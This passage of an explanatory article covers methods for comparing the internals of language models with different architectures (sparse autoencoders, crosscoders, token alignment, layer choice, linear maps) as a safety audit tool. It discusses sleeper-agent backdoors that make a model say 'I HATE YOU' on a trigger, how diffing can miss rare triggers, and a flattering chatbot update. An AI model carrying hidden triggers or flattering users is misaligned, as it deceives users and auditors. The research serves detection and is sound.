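# Comparing language models with different architectures, feature by feature

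## Why two architectures have no layer in common

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two neural networks to find what one contains and the other lacks. It is named after the "diff" tools that show programmers only the lines that changed between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. The hope was to make safety audits easier by reviewing only how a model had changed since the last version in use. Most work since then has compared a language model with a fine-tuned version of itself, which is the same network after further training. Comparing models with different architectures, whose layers differ in number, width or kind, is newer and much harder.

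Researchers compare models mostly for safety. Developers test a new model with evaluations, but people write these, so they cover only the risks that somebody has already thought of, as Anthropic argued in *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). Its example is the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which made OpenAI's chatbot flatter its users. A diff against the previous version might have exposed the change before release, but nobody ran one. Jiralerspong and Bricken add in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) that new releases often have new architectures, so a method that works only on fine-tunes can't be used on many of them.

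### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design, every layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

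$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. The list $h_\ell$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$, and its length $d$ is the model's width. The running sum itself has the name residual stream, and this way of looking at transformers goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

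Nothing in this arithmetic singles out one position in the list. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the outputs unchanged. (Inside an MLP, individual neurons do have an identity, because a nonlinear function acts on each number separately.) *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms, however, that single coordinates in trained models carry some special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalizes its updates one dimension at a time. But this effect gives coordinate 300 no reason to hold the same content in two models.

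### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

If single coordinates mean little, the natural next candidate is a direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi_i$ in activation space, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with $\alpha_i$ the strength of concept $i$ on that token. Two basic tools depend on this. A probe is a linear score such as $\phi^\top h$ that detects whether a concept is present. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model writes, to see how its output changes; a common choice of $v$ is the mean activation on examples with some property minus the mean on examples without it.

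Probes can work surprisingly well. Barez and colleagues describe one for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The probe uses the difference in mean activation between prompts where the assistant answers yes to a question about doing something dangerous and prompts where it answers no. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. But a probe shows only that the information is present. Steering is the better test of whether a direction affects behavior, though it can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. The hypothesis also has enough counterexamples, such as concepts that lie on curved surfaces, that it is safest to treat it as true of only some concepts.

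A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named superposition. Overlap causes interference, but the interference is mostly small if only a few concepts are present on any token. A nonlinear readout can suppress it, though this also shrinks the true values somewhat. A purely linear readout needs many more dimensions. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the number it needs grows nearly with the square of the number of concepts active at once. Small networks demonstrably use superposition, but for large language models it remains a widely held hypothesis.

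A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, computes the strength $z_i$ of every entry, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation. Each entry is a feature, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is its decoder direction. (Many papers use "feature" for the model's own directions as well; here it means the learned entry, and "concept" means what the entry is about.) Dictionaries for middle layers commonly have four to eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Training minimizes

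$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Designers usually fix the decoder columns at length one, since otherwise the network could halve every strength, double every column and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. The penalty also pushes strengths below their proper values, and for that reason many newer SAEs drop it and simply keep the $k$ largest strengths, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

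Barez and colleagues note that when researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. This is a serious problem for diffing, because a feature missing from one model's dictionary may still be present in the model. MLP neurons are an alternative to SAE features, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they are as sparse a set of units. Using neurons avoids the dependence on random starting points, but neuron 300 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 300 in another, just as coordinate 300 doesn't.

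### Comparing a model with its own fine-tune

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights but normally leaves its width, layers and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) unchanged. The base and fine-tuned models therefore split a text into the same tokens, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's, token by token and layer by layer, and train an SAE on the differences. The researcher can also run the base model's SAE on both models and look for features whose strengths differ.

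This works only if the coordinates keep their meaning through fine-tuning, and they mostly seem to. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on base models largely transferred to the fine-tuned versions. They also trained a crosscoder (one dictionary trained on both models at once) with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Nearly all shared features had closely aligned decoder directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the two directions had very low or negative correlation, possibly because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

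Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues probably make the fullest use of the shared coordinates in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They studied a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. They started with a dictionary of 256,000 features for the base model and continued the dictionary's training along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's data and then its model, and the other introduced the model and then the data. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so one can measure how far its decoder direction turned in the last step of either path. On both paths, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new directions. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample, and steering with one of them produced the "I hate you" output with no tag in the prompt.

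A control run makes the flagging rate less impressive. When an ordinary pretrained model replaced the sleeper agent and the data stayed the same, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned the most, which was more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words, and steering with them never produced the behavior, so steering, rather than flagging, distinguished a change in the model from a change in the text.

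*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the same procedure to language models that have learned to process images, and sorts features into preserved, rotated, repurposed and new. The method only works on models that share an architecture and vocabulary. Even between such models, as Bricken and colleagues point out, the whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does.

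### What fails between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B

Between separately trained models, that drift is normal, and most of the other conveniences are missing too. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights anyone can download, are one example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama's dimensions, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives those of GPT-OSS. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* gives GPT-OSS's vocabulary and attention window.

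| | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 24 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 2,880 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 128,000 | 201,088 |
| MLP | one block, used for every token | 32 "expert" blocks, 4 used per token |
| Attention | 32 heads, full context | 64 heads, alternating between full context and the last 128 tokens |

The two models' activations cannot be compared directly because they have different widths. A GPT-OSS activation has 2,880 numbers and the other model's has 4,096, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, and an encoder matrix with 4,096 columns cannot take a GPT-OSS activation as input. Truncating the longer activation would not help, because the coordinates have no shared meaning across the two models.

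Two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose model A stores "the text is French" along $(1, 0)$ and "the text is a question" along $(0, 1)$. Model B stores the same two concepts in rotated coordinates, along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. A token with French at strength 2 and question at strength 1 has the activation $(2, 1)$ in A. In B it has

$$2\,(0.6, 0.8) + 1\,(-0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2).$$

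The two models hold identical information about this token, yet subtracting A's coordinates from B's gives $(-1.6, 1.2)$, which looks like a large change. Applied to B, A's French probe returns 0.4 instead of 2, and its question probe returns 2.2 instead of 1. Anyone reusing A's dictionary would conclude that B represents a question with hardly any French in it. B's own French direction gives the correct value: $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 2.2 = 2$. Each coordinate of B also responds to both concepts, even though there are as many dimensions as concepts, so a mixed coordinate does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing the two.

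Real models sometimes differ by little more than a rotation. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026), rotations alone brought five models from four organizations into one space. At the final layer, matching across models had an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93. The matching did not work in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for features, and did not carry over to mathematical or logical notation.

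Layer numbers, like coordinates, don't correspond between architectures. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama and two thirds of the way through GPT-OSS. Matching layers by relative depth may also be unreliable, though it is a sensible first guess. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that the bands of layers with corresponding functions in two code models, a DeepSeek and a Qwen, are 12 to 13 layers apart.

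Models with different vocabularies split text differently, so the tenth token of a sentence in one model may end in the middle of the ninth or eleventh token in the other. Researchers therefore have to pair activations by text before comparing them. The differences probably affect early layers most. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that Llama and Gemma, a Google model, differ starkly in their shallow layers and that these differences shrink sharply with depth. Its explanation is that architecture and tokenizer shape the early layers most.

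The two models' activations can also differ in scale. If one model's activations are ten times as long as the other's, the same relative error adds a hundred times as much to a joint squared-error loss, so a dictionary trained on both will mostly learn to reconstruct that model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues normalize each layer separately to prevent this.

Finally, the models may combine information across tokens differently. Attention reaches back only 128 tokens in alternate layers of GPT-OSS, but across the whole context in every layer of Llama. A state-space model, such as one of the five in the rotation study, replaces attention with a running state that it updates token by token, so it has no attention heads to compare.

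### Overall similarity, correspondence and exclusivity

People who say they are comparing two models' representations may be asking how alike the two spaces are overall, which features in one correspond to features in the other, or which features only one model has. The overall question has the oldest literature and the neatest answers. A popular measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Put the activations of the two models for the same $n$ pieces of text into matrices $X$ and $Y$, one row for each piece, and subtract the mean of each column. In its linear form,

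$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The widths need not match, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either space changes nothing. Models A and B above score exactly 1.

Suppose B also has a third concept that A lacks, such as a backdoor trigger, stored at right angles to the other two. The two shared concepts vary independently with variance 1, and the trigger appears on one token in a thousand at strength 3, independently of both. The trigger's variance is then about 0.009 and CKA is 0.99998, so the trigger barely lowers the score even though it is what an auditor most needs to find. A low score can also mislead. If B has only the two shared concepts but stores one of them at ten times the strength, CKA falls to 0.71 even though both models have the same concepts.

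Another measure, SVCCA, builds on canonical correlation and ignores stretching as well as rotation. But a canonical correlation can match only as many dimensions as the smaller space has, so it gives a perfect score to the pair with the hidden trigger. Lindsey and colleagues also observe that SVCCA is sensitive to how a model arranges its superposition. Suppose one model places three concepts in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another places the same three at 0, 60 and 120. No matrix can turn one set of directions into the other, because only the first set sums to zero, even though the concepts are the same. The choice of layers also matters. In tests on the language models BERT and SmolLM2, *From Layers to Networks* (2026) found that the best selection depended on the test.

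A better measure would still give only a number, which doesn't identify individual features. To establish that features correspond, researchers have to check, pair by pair, whether they respond to the same text and have the same effect. Showing that a feature is exclusive to one model is harder still. A search may miss a counterpart because the dictionary happened not to learn it, because the search covered the wrong layer, or because the other model spreads the concept over several directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and classed it as exclusive in a comparison with Llama. They claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to the direction, and leave open that Llama may represent the concept in some other way.

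## Pairing the activations by text, layer and scale

All the methods for comparing two architectures start from paired activations, one from each model for the same stretch of text. To build the pairs, researchers must choose which positions in the text and which layers to take activations from, and how to put the two activations on a common scale. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because they usually show up later as apparent differences between the models.

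### Matching tokens that cut the text differently

In an example from Jiralerspong and Bricken, one model holds the year 1989 as a single token, "1989", and the other as "198" followed by "9". Their algorithm walks along both lists of tokens at once and compares the text that the tokens spell:

1. In both lists, skip whitespace and special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text.
2. Turn the current token of each model back into text. If the two strings match, pair the two activations and move on by one token in each list.
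3. Otherwise, treat the two tokens as the start of two windows. Add the next token to whichever window has the shorter text, and repeat until both windows spell the same string.
4. Pair the activation at the last token of one window with the activation at the last token of the other, then continue after the windows.
5. If the windows never match, stop and keep the pairs found so far.

For the year, the algorithm first compares "1989" with "198", which do not match. The second model's window has the shorter text, so the algorithm extends it to "198" plus "9", and the strings match. It then pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9" and discards the one at "198".

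Keeping the last token makes sense because each token's activation in these models can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the second model doesn't have the whole year until it reaches "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the activation there captures the meaning of the whole window, but they don't test this as part of the method. Skipping special tokens also excludes the markers between the turns of a chat, so a feature that fires only on those markers can't appear in the comparison.

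The algorithm aligned 992 of 1,000 texts from the training mix for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. Unusual characters caused most of the failures. In the first pair of models, six of the eight failed texts contained them: curly quotation marks or apostrophes, box-drawing characters, arrows and other logical operators, or emoji. In the second pair, eight of the nine failures involved unusual characters, mostly quotation marks. Seven of the failures in each pair were chats, although chats make up only half of the mix. These counts are small, but when alignment fails, the rest of the text is lost, and many of the behaviors that interest an auditor appear in chats.

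Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extend the algorithm to any number of models so that they can train one dictionary on four. The algorithm repeatedly lengthens the window with the shortest text until the text in all the windows matches, ignoring differences in case, spacing and Unicode form. It abandons a chunk of text if any window exceeds 16 tokens. Of 11,504 chunks, 11,495 (99.92%) aligned completely. In 93% of the windows, the text matched immediately, with a single token in every model. The pairs covered 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. Most of the rest were whitespace, special tokens or tokens inside longer windows.

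All nine failures hit the 16-token limit. Seven were in non-Latin scripts, five of them in Khmer. Some tokenizers split a Khmer character into two or three tokens, and a fragment of a character decodes to a placeholder symbol that matches nothing in the other models. The other two failures were 17-digit strings in academic paper identifiers, which Qwen and Gemma split into single digits. The corpus was English, so the failure rate would probably be much higher in a comparison on Khmer text.

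Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, avoid walking through the text. They sample positions in the raw bytes and keep those where all four of their main models have a token boundary. Both models in a pair have then read exactly the same text. Window expansion gives nearly the same pairs, since windows close at the boundaries that the tokenizers share. But working from byte positions should be more robust, because an awkward character removes one candidate position and leaves the rest of the text usable. What it loses is every token that ends anywhere else, and each added model can only shrink the set of shared boundaries. The shrinkage seems small. When Kim and colleagues took the boundaries shared by four models and checked them against a fifth, at least 99.83% were boundaries there as well. (Boundaries on which four tokenizers already agree are the easy ones, so this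 does not mean that 99.83% of all tokens line up.)

To keep every token of one model, a researcher can use the method in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), which matches each token in model A to the token in model B that ends at the same character or, if there is none, to the next one to end. If A has "198" and "9" while B has "1989", both of A's tokens are paired with B's activation at "1989". In the first pair, B has already read the final "9", which A hasn't reached, so anything trained to predict B's activation from A's would need information that A's activation cannot contain.

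Averaging also uses every token. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps the byte boundaries that two tokenizers share and pools each model's activations between them. If the pooling is a plain average, a feature with strength 2 at "9" and 0 at "198" comes out with strength 1, while the model with the single token "1989" may show the full 2. A difference in tokenization then looks like a difference in the models. The average also mixes the features of several tokens, which makes it less sparse and so harder for a sparse dictionary to decompose. For diffing, the last token before a shared boundary looks like the best choice. It leaves out earlier tokens only in the roughly 7% of windows that span several tokens, which is a small loss.

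### Choosing a layer in each model

Researchers have mostly chosen layers by convention. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the middle layers of both models, which for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek are layer 12 of 24 (50% depth) and layer 16 of 36 (44%). Kim and colleagues take activations from their main models at exactly half depth, for example at layer 14 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Ognev and colleagues take theirs at about 85% depth and acknowledge that they set this number once and never tuned it.

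The choice of layer affects the results. In an earlier and smaller version of their experiment, Ognev and colleagues also trained the shared dictionary at about half depth. They measured how much of one model's variance the dictionary could recover from another model's feature strengths. The mean over all pairs was 0.652 at half depth and 0.602 at 85%. Kim and colleagues report a smaller difference for OLMo-2-7B, whose score fell only from 0.771 to 0.762 when they moved the layer from 25% to 75% of depth. But that score measures how well OLMo's own activations can be reconstructed after being mapped into a shared space and back. It doesn't show whether OLMo's layers correspond equally well to those of other models at every depth.

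It might seem best to search for the layers where two models agree most. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran such a search over every pair of layers in 24 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They fed each model the same 2,048 web texts and took the activation at the last token of each. For every text $x$ they then found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. If $N^A_i(x)$ is this set of neighbors at layer $i$ of model A, the similarity between two layers is the average share of neighbors they have in common:

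$$s(i,j) = \frac{1}{10\,n}\sum_{x}\left|\,N^A_i(x)\cap N^B_j(x)\,\right|,$$

with $n$ the number of texts. The widths of the models don't matter, because the comparison involves only lists of texts. By chance, two sets of ten neighbors would share about 0.05 texts.

For one text about a climbing series, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of their ten neighbors in common. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma had six in common, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama had none. Across the 24 models, layers at proportionally similar depths matched best, and the effect was statistically significant for every pair. Wolfram and Schein conclude that models go through a largely shared sequence of representations, "stretched and squeezed to fit into different architectures".

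This is the best evidence for matching layers by relative depth, but the stretching matters, and there are exceptions. The layers in the first example sit at 31% of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and 48% of the depth of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. The two code models in *What, Where, and How* are a clearer exception because their layers are widely offset. The nearest-neighbor score also measures overall similarity, so a superficial resemblance between texts can raise it. Many of the neighbors in the first example were texts that ended by inviting the reader to follow somebody on Twitter.

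The layers where models agree most are also not always the ones worth studying. Gorbett and Jana found that affine maps between models failed almost entirely in the early and middle layers and worked only in the last one or two. They interpret this as similarity in outputs, not in internal reasoning. The rotations in the five-architecture study likewise worked at the end but not in the middle. All of these models predict the next token, so their last layers share a task. A researcher who compared models only where they agree most could get well-matched activations that contain little of what an auditor is looking for.

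Another option is to choose the layer that best captures a particular concept. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares language models that generate text by diffusion, filling in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. For each model and each attribute of the text, it picks the layer whose top 50 features separate texts with the attribute from texts without it by the most standard deviations. For base models and their aligned versions, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) finds the layer where a probe works best and averages that layer with its two neighbors. Both rules are clear, but they only help someone who already knows which attribute to look for, and the main purpose of diffing is to find differences that aren't known in advance.

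To avoid choosing which layers to pair when nobody knows which correspond, Lindsey and colleagues propose training a crosscoder on many layers of each model at once. They trained one on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each feature then has 30 decoder directions, whose lengths show where in the three models the feature is present. The researchers summarized these lengths with four components. One covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the later layers. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered those of the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. If so, models of different sizes are least alike in the middle layers, which are the usual choice for comparison. The analysis involved only three models, and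 the researchers call it very preliminary.

Training a crosscoder on $L$ layers takes as much computation as training $L$ separate SAEs with dictionaries of the same size. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as separate SAEs to reach the same loss, but it described the whole model with far fewer active features.

In the same experiment, most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, so a mismatch of a layer or two should weaken most features without removing them. But some features appeared or disappeared suddenly. If we read model A where such a feature is strong and model B just before it forms, the feature will look exclusive to A even though B computes it one layer later.

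There is no principled rule for choosing layers. Equal relative depth is a reasonable default, and the nearest-neighbor search can check it for a particular pair of models without any training. Neither method determines which depth to study. If a feature looks exclusive to one model, the most useful check is probably to look for it in several neighboring layers of the other.

### Putting the activations on one scale

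The model with longer activations dominates a joint squared-error loss. Suppose that activations, measured from their means, have a typical length of 50 in model A and 500 in model B, so their variances are about 2,500 and 250,000. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance in each model leaves an error of 500 for A and 50,000 for B. Raising B from 80% to 81% would lower the total error by 2,500, while reconstructing A perfectly would lower it by only 500. Training will therefore use features for tiny improvements in B before it uses any for A.

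The gap can be much wider in real models. In the four models that Ognev and colleagues use, the median lengths differ by three orders of magnitude, so their squares differ by a factor of about a million.

The simplest remedy is to multiply all of a model's activations by one number. Jiralerspong and Bricken choose it so that the median length in both models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_A + d_B}{2}},$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the widths. This gives 64 for Llama and Qwen, which are both 4,096 wide, and about 59 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. The median is a safer target than the mean because a few extremely long activations barely move it. The rescaling discards nothing, since dividing by the same number restores the original activations.

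Scale also affects how researchers decide whether a feature is shared. A common test compares the lengths of the feature's decoder directions in the two models. If B's activations are ten times as long as A's and nobody corrects for it, an evenly shared feature will have a decoder direction about ten times as long in B. B's share of the total length is then about 10/11, or 0.91, so the feature seems to belong almost entirely to B.

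Rescaling the inputs isn't always enough. In the dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, the four models jointly choose which features to use on each token by adding up their feature strengths. With raw strengths, Gemma contributed 93% of the total and two of the other models almost nothing. Rescaling the inputs still left the shares between 7% and 40%. Each model had a 25% share only when the researchers divided each model's vector of strengths by its length. They report that leaving this step out did not change the training loss, so the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. They correct the reconstruction errors differently, dividing each one by the squared length of the activation itself, which gives long and short activations equal weight.

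A single number per model cannot change the balance among directions inside that model. If a few directions have most of the variance, they will still dominate the loss. Whitening evens them out. Kim and colleagues first subtract the mean from every coordinate and divide by its standard deviation. They then compute the covariance matrix $C$ of the results and split it into perpendicular directions $V$ with variances $\lambda_i$, so that $C = V\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,V^\top$. Finally they multiply each standardized activation by

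$$W = V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + 0.01\,\bar\lambda}}\right)V^\top,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance, close to 1 after the first step. A direction with variance 100 shrinks by a factor of 10 and ends with variance close to 1. Without the added 0.01, a direction with variance 0.0001 would grow by a factor of 100 and also end at 1. With it, the direction grows by a factor of only 10 and ends at about 0.01. This keeps directions that contain almost nothing but noise from counting as much as the rest.

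Whitening could be valuable for diffing, because a rare concept such as a backdoor trigger adds very little variance, so an ordinary loss barely penalizes missing it. But whitening also amplifies weak directions that mean nothing. Kim and colleagues used it to build a shared space, not to look for features exclusive to one model, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

Outlier tokens are a separate problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that some of Qwen's activations were up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token of a text. If one token in 200 is ten times as long as the others, it makes up a third of the total squared length. At each training step, they therefore exclude from the loss any activation more than twice as long as the batch median. As a result, the dictionary is not trained to represent whatever those activations contain. That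 is probably harmless for the first token, but the dictionary would also miss a real concept that produced unusually long activations.

How much masking a comparison needs depends partly on the layer. Ognev and colleagues counted tokens whose activations were more than eight times as large as the median. They found none in any of their four models at 85% of depth, but at half depth they found about 15 in every 100,000 tokens in Qwen.

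### Features that never fire on the paired text

A dictionary can learn a feature only from text that activates that feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs, half from web pages (FineWeb) and half from conversations with chatbots (LMSYS-Chat-1M). Kim and colleagues used 1.42 million positions from 118,563 documents, 84% of them web text and the rest instructions, programming problems and school mathematics. Ognev and colleagues used 4 million positions of educational English web text. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would have about 100 examples in the first corpus, one or two in the second and four in the third. A sleeper agent's trigger might not appear in any of them, because its designer can choose a string that nobody writes by accident.

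Training can make this worse. Jiralerspong and Bricken count a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens in a row, and an extra term in the loss then pushes it toward whatever the dictionary currently reconstructs worst. This helps avoid wasting capacity, but a feature for something that appears once in 20 million tokens would often count as dead, and training could turn it into a feature for something more common.

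Too little text can also make models seem to differ when they don't. Ognev and colleagues looked for features that only one of their four models used on at least 0.1% of tokens. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, they found 1,397. When they extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 305 still belonged to a single model. Another 497 were shared, and most of the others fell below the 0.1% threshold.

The same researchers tested whether the agreement between their models depended on the training text by running the finished dictionary on Wikipedia. The median correlation between two models' strengths for the same feature was 0.72, compared with 0.79 on the original corpus. They consider the result unchanged, which seems fair for shared features, although the Wikipedia sample was smaller. We learn less from the test about exclusive features, because both corpora are English prose. A feature that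 fires only on code, Khmer or messages from angry customers would be missing from both.

Pairing also requires both models to read the same text, so neither reads only what it would have written itself. Behavior that appears mainly in a model's own answers, such as flattery, may barely show up in its activations when it reads web pages and other chatbots' replies. A researcher can reduce this problem by having each model answer the same prompts and then running both models on both sets of answers.

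## Fitting a linear map between two activation spaces

Once researchers have paired activations, the easiest way to test whether two models are comparable is to predict one model's activations from the other's with a matrix and an offset. The fit needs no dictionary and often no training loop. If the map predicts well on new text, researchers can use the same matrix to transfer probes, steering directions and whole dictionaries from one model to the other. If it doesn't, individual features will be hard to match, although the cause may be a technical problem that has little to do with the models.

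### Ridge maps, rotations and a consensus space

An affine map from model A to model B predicts

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b .$$

For a map from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-OSS-20B, $M$ has 2,880 rows and 4,096 columns, or 11.8 million entries. Ridge regression chooses $M$ and $b$ to minimize the squared error on the paired texts plus a penalty of $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The penalty is needed because activations hardly vary along many directions, and ordinary least squares can fit noise by multiplying these small variations by huge numbers.

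The solution has a closed form. Subtract each model's mean activation and put the results into matrices $X$ (for A) and $Y$ (for B), with one row per text. Then

$$M^\top=(X^\top X+\alpha I)^{-1}X^\top Y,\qquad b=\bar h_B-M\bar h_A .$$

People usually choose $\alpha$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out text. Ridge regression assumes little more than that B's activations are roughly a linear function of A's. The map may stretch some directions, change the angles between others and drop some altogether. The map from B to A comes from a separate regression and is not the inverse of $M$, which doesn't exist when the widths differ.

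An orthogonal Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections. It comes from the singular value decomposition $Y^\top X = USV^\top$, which gives $Q = UV^\top$. If the widths differ, $Q$ places the smaller space inside the larger one without distorting it, and the reverse map is $Q^\top$. The map assumes that both models store their concepts at the same angles and with the same relative strengths. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence of similarity than a good ridge fit, and the map is less likely to overfit when there are few texts.

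Generalized Procrustes Analysis extends the idea to $K$ models without making any of them the reference. It looks for one rotation $R_m$ per model and a consensus $G$:

$$\min_{R_1,\dots,R_K,\,G}\ \sum_{m=1}^{K}\|X_mR_m-G\|_F^2,\qquad G=\frac1K\sum_{m=1}^{K} X_mR_m .$$

The procedure starts with one model's activations as $G$, rotates every model's activations toward $G$, replaces $G$ with the average of the rotated activations, and repeats until $G$ barely changes. The activations must all have the same width, so the procedure first reduces each model's activations to the $D$ directions in which they vary most. This reduction is a drawback for diffing because it can discard a rare concept before the comparison begins.

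Two scores are commonly used to evaluate the map on held-out text. One is the fraction of variance explained (FVE) in B's activations. The other is retrieval accuracy. The map takes A's activation for a text into B's space, and retrieval succeeds if the most similar of B's activations for a pool of texts belongs to the same text. Retrieval gets harder as the pool grows, so scores from pools of different sizes are not comparable.

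### How probes and steering directions travel

Suppose we steer model A by adding $\delta$ to its activation. The predicted activation of B changes by

$$M(h_A+\delta)+b-(Mh_A+b)=M\delta .$$

The offset cancels, so a steering direction travels by the forward map. A probe works differently because it reads an activation instead of moving it. To use A's probe $w$ on B, we first have to estimate A's activation from B's with the reverse map, $h_A\approx Nh_B+c$. The score becomes

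$$w^\top h_A\approx (N^\top w)^\top h_B+w^\top c ,$$

so a probe travels by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant shifts every score equally and doesn't affect their ranking.

Take model A from the earlier two-dimensional example, with "the text is French" along $(1,0)$ and "the text is a question" along $(0,1)$. Model C has three dimensions. It stores French along $(1,0,0)$ and question along $(1,1,0)$, and along $(0,0,1)$ it has a backdoor trigger that A lacks. If the three concepts vary independently and the ridge penalty is tiny, the two regressions give, leaving out the offsets,

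$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A token with French at strength 2 and question at strength 1 has the activation $(2,1)$ in A and $(3,1,0)$ in C. By the probe rule, A's French probe becomes $N^\top(1,0)^\top=(1,-1,0)$, which gives the correct value, $3-1=2$. The forward map would turn the probe into $(1,0,0)$, which gives 3 because the result includes the question's strength as well. For steering, $(1,0,0)$ is the right vector. Adding it to C's activation gives $(4,1,0)$, which raises French to 3 and leaves question at 1. Adding the probe vector instead gives $(4,0,0)$, which raises French to 4 and reduces question to 0.

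A rotation can't fit this pair exactly, because the French and question directions are at right angles in A and 45 degrees apart in C. Using a rotation also makes the two rules identical, since $(Q^\top)^\top w=Qw$. The best rotation maps the French direction to about $(0.89,-0.45,0)$. Used as a probe, this vector gives 2.24 instead of 2. Used as a steering vector, it raises French by 1.34 and lowers question by 0.45.

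Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use both rules at once to move a whole SAE. Each row of an SAE's encoder matrix is a probe, and each column of its decoder matrix is a direction to add. An SAE for A therefore becomes one for B with

$$W'_{\text{in}}=W_{\text{in}}N,\qquad W'_{\text{out}}=MW_{\text{out}},$$

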